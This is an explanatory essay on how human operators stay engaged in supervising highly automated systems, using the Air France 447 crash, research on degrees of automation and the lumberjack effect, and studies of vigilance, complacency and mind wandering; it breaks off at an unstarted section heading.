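# Keeping operators of highly automated systems engaged without distracting them when the unexpected happens

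## Why supervising automation is hard, and how it failed on Air France flight 447

In a highly automated system, machines do most of the moment-to-moment work and a person supervises them. Airliners, power stations, chemical plants, drones and some cars run this way for long stretches. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call the person supervising the operator, whether that person is a pilot, a control-room technician or a driver. The operator has to check that the automation is working properly and take over when it fails or meets a situation its designers did not foresee.

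People supervising automation fail in two opposite ways. During uneventful hours, their attention drifts away from the system. When something happens, alarms and confusion can fix their attention on the wrong thing. A designer who addresses only the drift, for instance by adding reminders and livelier displays, may make the second failure more likely.

### What the operator does all night

An airline pilot in cruise rarely touches the flight controls. One such flight was Air France flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 and crashed early on 1 June, killing all 228 people aboard. Investigators know it in unusual detail because they recovered the flight recorders from the bed of the Atlantic. The BEA, the French authority that investigates air accidents, describes both the crash and the hours before it in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

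The Airbus A330 took off at 22:29 Universal Time. Shortly after midnight, when the surviving sound recording starts, the autopilot was holding course and height and the autothrust was holding speed. The pilots' work was to keep a plan up to date. At 22:51 they had asked for weather reports from three Brazilian airports. At 00:31 the airline's dispatchers warned them of storm clouds along the route. They got the weather for Paris, queried one of their emergency diversion airfields and received an answer five minutes later, then asked for the weather at Dakar. At 01:35 they changed radio frequency to a new control centre. Between these tasks they talked about the air temperature, which was too high for them to climb above the clouds.

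The BEA considers this typical. Cruise crews trust the autopilot because it performs well, and they actively think about weather, fuel and possible diversions. They guard against malfunctions passively, by glancing over the instruments and relying on a warning if something breaks. The job therefore combines light planning with standing by for malfunctions, which is the part that justifies a pilot's training.

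### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the standby duty is so hard. She wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people expected.

She begins with designers who regard operators as unreliable and so try to remove them. But designers make errors too, and those errors cause operating problems. Designers also leave operators the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which nobody has planned much support. Other tasks stay with the operator because automating a rare mode of operation may cost more than the product is worth, or because the public may refuse a dangerous system with no human in it.

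The operator's remaining tasks are to monitor the automation and take over from it. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a novice overshoots and sends it oscillating around the target. After months of monitoring, the expert may perform like the novice. An operator who has lost this skill also cannot tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy handling. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

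Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. An operator also needs a current picture of the process, made up of predictions and half-formed decisions. Manual operators used to come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who must take over within seconds has to act without it.

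Bainbridge thought watching was the worse problem, although it looks easier. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, which found that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators therefore need automatic alarms, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, she called it an impossible task for a person to check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the computer is there to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can.

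Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for its effects until it can correct no further. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but she also remarked that too many flashing red lights confuse the operator. Written procedures cannot cover everything, so it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

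The argument has held up well, but some parts of it matter more in some settings than in others. The half-hour limit was observed in people watching for rare signals with nothing else to do. Pilots in cruise also have weather, radio calls and fuel calculations to handle, and can be wide awake and busy. The points about fading skill and missing practice do not depend on boredom, and they mattered more on flight 447.

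### The terms, with cockpit examples

*Engagement* means paying enough attention to the system's current state and likely future to step in correctly and in time, which takes more than being awake and talking. A pilot is engaged in this sense if, before any instrument fails, they know which nose angle and thrust setting will keep the aircraft level.

An operator who is *out of the loop* no longer follows what the automation is doing and reacts slowly or wrongly when taking over. For example, if ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot counters the imbalance with more and more control input. A pilot who hasn't noticed this is caught by surprise when the autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls.

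*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. If the airspeed reading collapses in cruise, the pilot has to notice the drop, realise that a sensor has iced up and the aircraft has not slowed down, and expect the reading to come back, perhaps within a minute.

*Startle* is a fast bodily and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a hand jerking on the stick when lightning strikes the nose. *Surprise* is the reaction to an event that does not fit what the person expected, followed by an effort to explain it. A pilot who finds two tonnes less fuel than the flight plan predicts is surprised and looks for a reason, without being startled. *Automation surprise* is surprise caused by the automation itself. For example, a pilot dials in a gentle descent and the aircraft drops steeply, because the autopilot was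 in a different mode, where the number had a different meaning.

*Distraction* is attention drawn away from what matters most at that moment, sometimes by a real problem. For example, two pilots are distracted if they work on a faulty warning light while their aircraft loses height. An *unanticipated event* is one that the operator was not prepared for and that may not fit any procedure.

### Four minutes and twenty-three seconds

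Flight 447 carried three pilots so that each could rest. At about 02:00, as the aircraft approached a belt of tropical storms, the captain handed over to the two co-pilots and went to his bunk. The co-pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. He had several times brought up the storms and his wish to climb, without getting a clear answer. The co-pilot monitoring, in the left-hand seat, was 37 and had 4,479 hours on the type. At 02:08 he suggested turning about 12 degrees left to avoid something on the radar, and the flying pilot did so. They slowed down a little and switched on the engine de-icing.

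Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At 02:10 ice crystals probably blocked all three of the A330's probes. The measured speeds fell and disagreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which lacks the usual protection against a stall. In a stall the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

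| Time (UTC) | Seconds since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust. The flying pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:10 | 5 | The stall warning sounds for about a second, and again briefly three seconds later. |
| 02:10:16 | 11 | The monitoring pilot announces that they have lost the speeds. |
| 02:10:18 | 13 | He begins reading out fault messages in no clear order, and continues for seven seconds. |
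| 02:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand airspeed display recovers. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots by climbing. |
| 02:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 02:11:37 | 92 | The monitoring pilot takes control. The flying pilot takes it back almost at once. |
| 02:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. Seconds later the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
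| 02:12:17 | 132 | The flying pilot lowers the nose, the speeds become valid and the stall warning sounds again. |
| 02:14:28 | 263 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea. |

The original fault was brief. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right-hand one for 61 at most. The BEA simulated the first 49 seconds without the flying pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, but its nose angle and height would have changed little. Gently correcting the roll would have kept it flying. The aircraft was lost because it climbed about 3,000 feet, which used up its speed.

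The procedure for unreliable airspeed began with setting a known nose angle and thrust from memory, but neither pilot called for it. This was partly because of what appeared on the screen that lists faults and proposes actions. A monitor in the flight control computers designed to detect blocked probes had triggered, but the screen showed only the consequences: autopilot off, autothrust off, protections lost. It gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. New messages that took priority also quickly replaced earlier ones. In the pilots' simulator session on this failure a few months earlier, the speed readings had disagreed but no fault messages had appeared, so the real event did not look like the one they had practised. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual handling at high altitude.

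The stall warning then misled the pilots. When measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air, which silenced the warning. Pulling the nose up could therefore stop the warning, and lowering the nose could restart it. On at least two occasions, the flying pilot responded to the renewed warning by pulling up. When the captain came into the cockpit, he heard the warning start and stop amid other noise, and he did not identify the stall either.

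The BEA compared seventeen similar events with other crews and found that those crews also struggled to understand the situation and rarely used the procedure, which suggests that the accident was not simply the result of two weak pilots. Many of the other crews thought the stall warning made no sense. Legal responsibility is still disputed. A Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026, overturning a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain within which the pilots acted, while Airbus had emphasised erratic crew behaviour. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

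### Drifting or captured?

The cockpit recording gives only limited support to the common view that automation had lulled the pilots of flight 447. Before the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilots were discussing the weather, adjusting the radar and warning the cabin crew about turbulence, and the BEA heard no sign of drowsiness. It could not rule out fatigue, because it had no data on how the crew had slept in Rio, and the co-pilot who relieved the captain said he had "dozed". Still, an eyelid-closure detector would probably not have raised an alert in the last ten minutes.

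The crew was not engaged with the part of the system that was about to fail. Nobody mentioned the risk of losing airspeed readings in ice crystals, although Air France had circulated information about such incidents. Nobody had a nose angle and thrust setting ready, and the captain left no instructions for crossing the storms. Even a busy, alert crew can fail to prepare in these ways, and the failures fit Bainbridge's account of unpractised knowledge better than her account of tired watching. These pilots did not anticipate the event, even though the manufacturer had a procedure for it.

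The first 46 seconds after the disconnection look much more like capture. The flying pilot was absorbed in levelling the wings, but his large side-to-side movements kept the roll going. The monitoring pilot turned to the messages. Then, for about twelve seconds, he looked at the flight path, saw that they were climbing and told his colleague to descend. The nose came down from over 10 degrees to about 6. The BEA judged his corrections imprecise but sufficient for the short term. Apparently satisfied, he went back to diagnosing the fault and switched the source of the right-hand speed display, which only prolonged the wrong reading there. He then concentrated on calling the captain. Those twelve seconds show the harm distraction did on this flight, since his attention to the flight path was already helping when it moved elsewhere.

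Two questions remain open, and both affect what a designer should do. One is why the flying pilot kept the nose up. Startle may explain why he first pulled back, but not why he kept pulling. The investigators' possible explanations include that he was fixated on the roll or the messages, that he was too overloaded to handle the aircraft, and that he was more or less consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted for half an hour. The recorders captured his hand movements, but he never said what he was trying to do.

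The other is whether the pilots heard the long stall warning. People under heavy visual load can fail to register a sound, and neither pilot mentioned the warning. But the flying pilot probably selected full thrust in response to it, so he may well have heard it and disbelieved it. He had reason to doubt it, because the earlier warnings had lasted a second or less, the aircraft was shaking in a way he may have associated with excessive speed, and many pilots believed that this type could not stall. If he did not hear the warning, he needed it in a different form, such as a visual signal. If he heard it and disbelieved it, a more intrusive signal alone would have changed little, and he needed training that made the warning believable at that altitude.

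### Why the answer is not simply less automation

Giving more of the flying back to pilots would keep their skills fresh, but the safety record is a reason not to do so wholesale. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal and killed 394 people on board. According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, none was a loss of control in flight, which is flight 447's category.

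Automation is part of the reason fatal loss-of-control accidents have become rarer. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports a fatal loss-of-control rate 90% lower for jets whose computers keep them within safe limits than for the previous generation, over more than 257 million flights by the end of 2023. This is a manufacturer's comparison, and the generations also differ in other equipment and crew training, so the whole reduction cannot be attributed to the computers, though it is hard to doubt that they helped. Flight 447 was an A330, which has this protection, but it crashed after the protection was lost, and its pilots had little practice flying without it.

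Designers therefore have to keep operators engaged with a machine that seldom needs them. But anything that holds operators' attention in quiet periods can keep holding it when an emergency starts, and may then distract them from what matters most.

Flight 447 had examples of each kind. An altitude alert is useful when a crew has stopped watching its height. On that night it sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. It was correct, because the aircraft was leaving its assigned height, but after the first few seconds it gave the pilots no new information and added to the noise in the cockpit. The flight director, a pair of green bars in the middle of the main display, shows pilots where to point the aircraft. The bars vanished and reappeared several times in a new mode, and just before the stall they showed a command to climb. Planning a way over the clouds usefully occupied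 the flying pilot in cruise, but it may also have given him the idea of climbing.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea beyond automation to training, procedures and design. They use "irony" for any solution that increases the problem it was meant to reduce.

Making every signal quieter does not remove the conflict. The BEA points out that signs of trouble must be strong enough to draw a crew's attention from whatever it is doing, and the falling airspeed was far less noticeable than the autopilot's disconnection alarm. The pilots therefore noticed the disconnection first and had to work backwards to its cause. Signals would have to become more or less noticeable as their importance changed from one second to the next, which requires designers to decide in advance what will matter most during an event they may not have imagined. The designers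 of flight 447's aircraft had anticipated blocked probes and built a monitor to detect them, but they provided no message to tell the crew.

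## Deciding what the machine does and what the person keeps

The designers of flight 447's aircraft automated the monitoring of its probes but left the crew to interpret what the monitor detected, and the crew had little attention to spare for it. Designers have to divide the work between machine and person for every function they automate. To avoid leaving operators with the arbitrary collection of tasks that Bainbridge criticised, they need a way to describe the possible divisions and evidence of how each one affects the person who may have to take over.

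### Four stages of work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the field its most influential description of how people and machines share work. It divides the work into four stages, modelled on how people handle information: gathering it, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out that action. A machine can do a lot or a little of the work at each stage.

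This table shows the range from fully manual to fully automatic collision avoidance in an airliner. The middle four rows are the two displays and two kinds of advice that Wickens (2021) compares in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. The top and bottom rows add the fully manual and fully automatic cases.

| What the machine does | Stage it reaches | What the pilots still do |
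|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Spot the other aircraft, judge the danger, decide and manoeuvre |
| Displays all nearby aircraft | Gathering | Work out which one is a threat, decide and manoeuvre |
| Displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat | Analysing | Decide what to do and manoeuvre |
| Offers options, such as climbing or turning left | Choosing, in part | Pick an option and fly it |
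| Orders a climb | Choosing, almost entirely | Obey or refuse, and fly the climb |
| Orders a climb and flies it | Carrying out | Watch, and intervene if the climb is wrong |

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that displays nearby traffic and orders a climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre, though on some aircraft types the autopilot can do it.

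Each step down the table raises the *degree of automation*, which is how much of the noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting the machine does. The degree is only a rank, so we can say that a system that orders a climb is more automated than one that displays traffic, but not by how much. Some pairs of designs cannot even be ranked, such as a system that analyses the traffic very well but gives no advice and one that analyses it crudely but suggests a few options.

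### The lumberjack effect

A higher degree of automation should help more while the machine works and do more harm when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because Wickens compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested it in 2014 with a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 18 experiments published from 1990 onwards. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation.

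Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with ranks. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to +1, when they match. Averaging over the experiments gave these figures:

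| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit to routine performance is well supported. The evidence that more automation worsens performance after a breakdown is weaker, since five of the nine experiments found this effect, three found no relation and one showed the opposite trend. Workload usually fell or stayed the same with more automation, but in two experiments it rose steeply. These results are rank correlations, which show the direction and consistency of a relation, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many seconds or errors a higher degree of automation will add.

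The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments where the more automated system helped to choose the action as well as analyse the situation. The average was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the laboratory of one of the meta-analysis's authors, so the −0.90 deserves much less confidence than its size suggests. That makes it weak evidence for a simple design rule of automating the analysis freely and being careful about automating the choice.

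Differences in memory and attention could still explain the boundary. People remember better what they have produced themselves, so a controller who chose a manoeuvre understands the traffic better than one who accepted it from a machine. A higher degree of automation also frees operators to do other work, and those who do so look less at the automated task.

An experiment with a simulated NASA robot arm shows the effect. Participants had to move the arm to a target using three camera views. Some steered by hand, some also had an orange line on the screen marking the correct path, and others had an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice, they completed six runs in which the automation worked perfectly. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. Participants with the autopilot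 were the fastest and most accurate in the routine runs but did worst on the seventh. The line alone helped less in the routine runs but did very little harm when it was wrong.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), argued that those four gave little support for applying the lumberjack effect to complex work. With more automation, airline pilots in one experiment did better in routine use, while military personnel in another did worse. The other two, one with military personnel and one with air traffic controllers, showed no effect on any of the measures compared. Some of these null results mean little, however, because one military experiment had six participants and the other had three per condition.

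Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), with licensed operators in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. The data came from an experiment that the Halden research project in Norway had run in 2002 for a different purpose. A computerised procedure system helped crews test the valves that relieve excess pressure. Eight crews each worked at all four of the system's settings, which ranged from manual to highly automated.

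For about half an hour the crew opened and closed small control valves and checked that each relief valve had shut afterwards. One relief valve stuck open, and the procedure system could not continue. The crew was supposed to stop the flow by closing a second valve, the block valve. Then a fault elsewhere in the plant made the stuck valve dangerous, as did a later automatic reactor shutdown, and each time the crew had to close the block valve quickly.

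The degree of automation did not significantly affect how fast or how well the crews responded, or their workload. Their measured situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and worse cooperation with the machine at the higher settings, which does fit the prediction.

Two other nuclear experiments had similar results. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning described one in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting the response to failures, though the participants were mostly engineers and worked alone. In the other, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the recordings and performance scores for operators who had fallen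 out of the loop. They had plant experts examine 17 probable cases, but did not find the loss of performance they had expected.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the valve experiment could not settle the question. Their main objection was that a relief valve failed but the support system never did. A more automated assistant that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could show at most one side of a trade-off between routine performance and handling failures. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference.

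Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators had rated how important various plant readings were, and their answers were compared with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had been too quick to discount the operators' own ratings.

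Jamieson and Skraaning responded to the point about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios. With the larger set, the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). They interpreted the operators' ratings cautiously because operators who were unfamiliar with a new tool, or disliked it, could give the same answers.

The objection about numbers is therefore much weaker, but those about routine performance and awareness still stand. The experiment is decent evidence that professional crews can handle a plant fault while using highly automated procedures, but poor evidence of what they would do if the procedure system showed a wrong step as though it were correct, as the orange line did in the robot-arm experiment.

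### What counts as an automation failure

How much that difference matters depends on which failures a designer should expect. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) reviews three aviation events and proposes a classification of automation failures. In the simplest kind, part of the automation breaks or contains a programming error. In a systemic failure, the automation may run as its designers intended, but on bad sensor data or in conditions they had not planned for. Skraaning and Jamieson put hidden modes and misleading advice in a separate group, as breakdowns between the person and the machine.

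Turkish Airlines flight 1951 is an example of a systemic failure. As the aircraft approached Amsterdam in 2009, the autothrottle was not broken, but a faulty height sensor led it to cut the engines to idle too early, and the aircraft stalled. Flight 447 is another example, because its autopilot disconnected as designed when the speed readings disagreed. By this standard, the stuck relief valve also counts as an automation failure, since it prevented the procedure system from continuing.

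Fifteen commentaries followed. One was otherwise critical of the nuclear study but accepted that the stuck valve resembled many real automation failures, which weakens the main objection raised in 2020. Another reviewed driving experiments and found only two that had staged a systemic failure. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), thought the classification was irrelevant to designers. He saw the task of human factors as specifying how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and the result is still unsafe.

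Defenders of the lumberjack effect also cited accidents. They classed 58% of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron listed in 2019 as involving an operator who was out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This shows that the problem affects experienced professionals, but not that a lower degree of automation would have been safer overall, because the list leaves out every flight on which automation prevented an accident.

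### Tests from 2025

An air traffic control simulation published in 2025 makes the rule about automating analysis look less safe. Its 192 participants had to prevent conflicts, where two aircraft come too close together. One aid highlighted conflicts and near misses for people to resolve, while a more automated aid resolved the conflicts itself. The automation failed only once for each participant, which is closer to real work than the repeated failures in many experiments.

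People who had both aids noticed a failure of the resolving aid 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the resolving aid alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But when people had only one aid, the miss rate was 42 points higher for a failure of the highlighting than for a failure of the resolving aid. The lumberjack effect would predict the opposite, that a failure of the less automated aid does less harm to performance. People who had only the highlighting still made the decisions themselves, but they had apparently relied on it to tell them where to look, so they were more likely to miss that a decision was needed.

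Evidence from driving supports the more general worry. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand. They also overestimated their awareness and their readiness to respond. The study compared automation with none, so it is little help in choosing a degree of automation. But it suggests that operators' ratings of their own awareness, which the two sides of the nuclear dispute interpret differently, are weak evidence for either side.

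### A worked example

The routine benefit of a higher degree of automation is fairly easy to measure, but the size of the failure penalty is disputed. A small calculation with invented figures shows how much that penalty matters. Suppose a designer measures delays, errors and damage on a single scale and compares two versions of a system.

| Version | Routine cost per hour | Added cost of each failure |
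|---|---|---|
| Low degree of automation | 1.0 | 20 |
| High degree of automation | 0.8 | 60 |

If each version fails p times an hour on average, the expected loss per hour is 1.0 + 20p with the low degree of automation and 0.8 + 60p with the high degree. The two are equal when 40p = 0.2, so p = 0.005, or one failure in 200 hours. If failures are rarer than that, the high degree has the lower loss. At one failure in 1,000 hours, the hourly loss is 0.86 with the high degree and 1.02 with the low degree. At one in 100 hours, it is 1.4 with the high degree and 1.2 with the low degree.

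The break-even rate is always the routine saving divided by the extra cost of a failure. It therefore moves quickly if the failure penalty is smaller than the designer thought:

| Cost of a failure at the high degree | Cost of a failure at the low degree | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 1 in 200 hours |
| 40 | 20 | 1 in 100 hours |
| 30 | 20 | 1 in 50 hours |
| 20 | 20 | None |

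The bottom row shows the case that Jamieson and Skraaning's results make possible, in which professionals cope with failures equally well at both degrees of automation. The high degree then costs 0.2 less per hour however often the machine fails, and the designer should choose it. If professionals do cope worse at the high degree and a failure can kill, the low degree is the better choice. With failure costs of 20,000 and 60,000 and the same routine costs, the break-even rate is one failure in 200,000 hours, and no simulator trial is long enough to show whether a system fails that rarely.

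The calculation also holds only if both versions fail equally often and the harm from a failure does not depend on how rare failures are. The second condition is doubtful. Wickens stresses that people respond worst to the first failure they meet, because they did not expect it. Making a machine more reliable may therefore make each remaining failure more harmful, so halving the failure rate would reduce the total harm by less than half.

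### The choices open to a designer

One choice is to automate most of the gathering and analysis of information and leave the decision to the operator. This suits work in which the operator has time to think and a wrong automatic action would be hard to undo. The robot-arm result supports this choice, as does the 2014 team's advice to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would be serious. The team also rejected an older rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each step up seemed to add some risk. The weakness of this choice, which the 2025 air traffic experiment exposed, is that the operator needs some way to notice what the analysis has left out.

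The case for letting the machine choose is much stronger when there is no time to think. Two aircraft on a collision course may have less than a minute, and if each crew picked its own manoeuvre, both might climb. TCAS coordinates its orders so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. High automation also makes sense where failures are rare and do little harm, or where trials with professional crews have found no failure penalty. The nuclear experiments offer some support for automating written procedures, provided that the designer also tests what happens when the system gives wrong instructions.

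A designer can also choose a high degree of automation and show the operator the information the automation uses. Wickens describes a test of this with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An automated aid recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft and was reliable until one recommendation sent an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants also had a display showing the aircraft's heights from the side. They did slightly better than the others in routine work, and their performance fell much less when the aid first failed. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch", though the experiment did not test how people cope when a less automated aid fails.

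The extra display helps without doing harm only if it stays correct when the automation goes wrong. In the 2025 experiment, when both aids failed together, people who had both missed failures at a rate 15 percentage points higher than people who had only the resolving aid. Two aids that depend on the same sensors are likely to fail together, as all three speed readings did on flight 447, which is a good reason to feed the display from a separate source where one exists.

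Finally, designers can let the degree of automation vary. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on a report for the US aviation regulator, recount that several airlines began with rigid numbered levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped them. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director on and off separately, so no single scale described what they were doing. The airlines now let pilots pick whatever combination suits the situation. Other systems change their own degree of automation during use, or let the person and the machine share control of one task. This flexibility lets pilots keep some of the flying for themselves, but they then have to know which functions are on and in which mode. In 38% of the cases on Gawron's list, someone had selected the wrong mode or disengaged the system by accident.

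## Holding attention during quiet periods

A reliable system leaves its operator with long stretches of nothing to do, however the designer divides the work. Operators lose track of such a system in at least three ways: they tire of watching it, trust it too much to check it, or think about something else. Any of these can lead to a missed signal, but they need different remedies.

### How watching fails

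The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in how often operators detect rare signals the longer they keep watch. They also react more slowly to the signals they catch, and improve after a break. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of research in *The vigilance decrement* and expect no single explanation to account for the decline. Two possible explanations are that observers get worse at telling a signal from the background and that they get more reluctant to report one.

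Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every event makes an impression of some strength on the observer, and that signals make a stronger impression on average than background events. The observer reports a signal when the impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals reported, F is the share of background events wrongly reported, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The threshold lies −z(F) above the background average. These invented figures show an observer at the start of a watch and two ways of getting worse:

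| Observer | Signals reported | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Later, more reluctant | 50% | 0.13% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Later, less sensitive | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both later observers miss half the signals and differ only in their false alarms, about 1 per 1,000 background events for the reluctant observer and 23 for the less sensitive one. An operator who sees few events in a shift may raise no false alarms in either case, so the plant's records will not show which problem they have. Laboratory researchers also have trouble identifying why people miss signals. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of a large data set in which lapses, moments when people did not respond at all, better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Designers need to know the cause because a brighter signal may help someone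 whose sensitivity has dropped, but not someone who has looked away.

Watching is also hard work, even though it looks idle. Grier (2003) pointed out that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding on a standard workload questionnaire. This fits the view that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them.

*Complacency* is checking a system too rarely because one assumes it is working. Complacent operators look at the automated part of the job less often, particularly when they have other work, and accept wrong advice from the machine. Complacency should grow with the machine's record of success, whereas the vigilance decrement grows with time on watch. Researchers have tried to measure complacency as a personal trait, with mixed success. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment in which 40 students watched an automated system for failures while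 they steered and managed fuel by hand. Students who scored high on a complacency questionnaire did worse at the watching, but they also did worse at the steering, which was not automated. Questionnaire scores correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and to everyday slips of attention (0.71). The questionnaire may therefore have measured inattention more than trust in automation.

*Mind wandering* is thinking about something other than the task. It makes reactions uneven and can begin in the first minute. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether complacency alone causes it. Sixteen novices supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes. The autopilot chose the wrong side 40% of the time in one session and 7% in the other. Participants trusted the worse autopilot less, rating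 it 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the better one. But their unrelated thoughts rose in much the same way in both sessions, from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. This suggests that complacency is not the only cause, though a study of sixteen people could have missed a small effect of trust, and complacency may take far longer than 50 minutes to develop.

### What pilots think about while the automation flies

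Better evidence about professionals comes from two simulator studies by Casner and Schooler, the second published as *Vigilance impossible* (2015). In the first, published in 2014, 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport. They had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and a set speed. Every two minutes, the experimenter asked what they were thinking about, which could be the task at hand, the wider flight (such as which approach they might get later), or something unrelated, such as dinner. Each pilot answered eight times, which gave 144 answers.

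The pilots used automation as they normally would. They could let the flight computer plan and fly the whole descent, or work out when to descend and dial in each altitude themselves.

| Situation when the experimenter asked | Answers | Task at hand | Wider flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer managing the descent | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Pilot selecting each height | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
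| On course to meet the height and speed limits | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Missing them | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Nobody operating the automation's controls | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |
| A pilot operating the controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |

When pilots used more automation, they thought less about the immediate task and more about the flight ahead, as advocates of automation promise. The level of automation made little difference to how often they had unrelated thoughts, which were three times as common when the descent was going well as when it was going badly. Fixing the faults in a cockpit computer may therefore give pilots more time to think about things unrelated to the flight.

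The comparison has weaknesses. The pilots chose their own level of automation, so those who left the descent to the computer may have done so at easier moments. Only 24 answers came from the less automated setting, and the 7% is two answers out of 28. The experiment also did not measure whether pilots who thought about the wider flight understood it better. The figures for unrelated thoughts are probably low for airline flying in general, since these pilots were busy and knew they were being observed, while a night flight over the Atlantic gives pilots far more opportunity for such thoughts.

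### A quarter of the callouts missed

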